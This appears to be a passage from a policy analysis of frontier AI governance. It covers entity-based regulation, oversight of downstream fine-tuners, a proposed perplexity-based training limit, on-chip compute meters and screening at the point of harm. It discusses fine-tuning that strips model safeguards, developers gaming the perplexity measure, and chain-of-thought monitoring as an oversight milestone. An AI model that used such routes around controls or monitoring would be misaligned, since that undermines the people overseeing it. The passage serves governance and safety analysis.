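In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. The rules could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. They could cover a company's security and internal use of models as well as its products, and a company couldn't avoid them by keeping each training run below a compute threshold. California's SB 53 is partly entity-based because it considers a company's revenue as well as the compute used to train its models.

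A company-based rule could improve decisions about whether to release weights, but it wouldn't cover someone who later modifies them on one GPU, because that person has almost no research budget. The rule could also miss a developer that built a strong open model cheaply or in a country without such a law.

Another option is to regulate the people and companies that modify models, often called downstream developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the paper on hardware, summarises work by Williams and colleagues, who favour voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before any direct regulation of downstream developers.

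Direct regulation would be most practical for businesses that sell modified models, since regulators can find their products. Ansari also includes model marketplaces among the intermediaries that could help with oversight. A marketplace could test uploads for weakened refusals, much as a hosted fine-tuning service could test adapters, but it would see only the models people chose to upload. A law against removing safeguards would also apply to private users, but investigators would usually learn of a violation only after someone had used the model to cause harm.

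### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Regulators could also base rules on what a model can do, but they would need a measure that works across developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

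loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

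Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it captures improvements in algorithms and data. A staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. If those figures include all later training, these models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

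Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's concerns. The first is that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with making models behave as intended. The second is that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

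Kaplan also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. In Lorica's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress might continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading laboratories, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if a limit led developers to put more effort into other kinds of training.

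Comparing developers also takes care, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. Measuring the loss per character would solve this. It may be harder to prevent developers from gaming the measure. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about.

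A perplexity limit applies to a model before anyone fine-tunes it, so it wouldn't detect the example run. It could help only by delaying stronger models, which would leave attackers with weaker ones to modify. For that to work, the developers of the leading open models would have to agree to the limit.

### Meters inside chips

A meter built into a GPU could monitor training on a privately owned computer, where there are no cloud records. The chip would count its own operations and stop when it reached an authorised limit. Ansari compares three designs:

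| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits check a licence and count down a usage allowance | The circuits are spread across the chip, with no single protective casing |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a tamper-proof casing monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip | Single point of failure, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |
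| Existing counters | The chip adapts performance counters that H100s already contain | The counters are for debugging, and people can reach them through the chip's firmware |

The security blocks would need little space. Ten thousand of them, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5%, to an H100's 80 billion.

None of the designs is ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development, because nobody has built a working prototype. By one estimate in the paper, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and it would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun in December 2026, meters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The GPUs that people already own would still lack meters, unless the existing counters proved good enough.

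Small runs would be hard to prevent even with a perfect meter. The meter would still count a run that used offloading, because the GPU would do nearly all the arithmetic. But the example run is only one day's normal work for the chip, so an annual allowance low enough to prevent it would leave the owner with less than a day's use per year. A guarantee processor might distinguish training from other work, but it would have the same problem as a cloud company, since harmless and harmful training look alike from the outside. Metering is therefore better suited to checking large training runs under a treaty.

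### Defence at the point of harm

A modified model usually has to act through something else to cause serious harm. For example, someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might have to order synthetic DNA. The supplier can compare the order with the genomes of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer got advice from a modified open model, a closed model or a textbook, so the supplier doesn't need to know about any fine-tuning.

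Ansari makes a similar distinction in *Beyond Training*. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, whereas controls outside it can remain in place. When someone runs a model at home, the AI company's own controls don't help, but a DNA supplier's checks still do.

The main objection is that each safeguard covers only one route to harm. DNA screening fails if a customer can find a supplier that doesn't screen, or if a dangerous sequence doesn't resemble anything on the list. It also doesn't protect against fraud or cyberattacks, which require other defences, such as payment checks by banks and prompt security updates.

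The quality of these defences already matters in cybersecurity, since the company systems that the British and American testers thought Kimi K3 could attack on its own were small and weakly defended. Better security would protect such companies from the original model, any modified version, and human attackers. But small companies often have no security staff, so much of the work would fall to the businesses that supply their software and run their networks.
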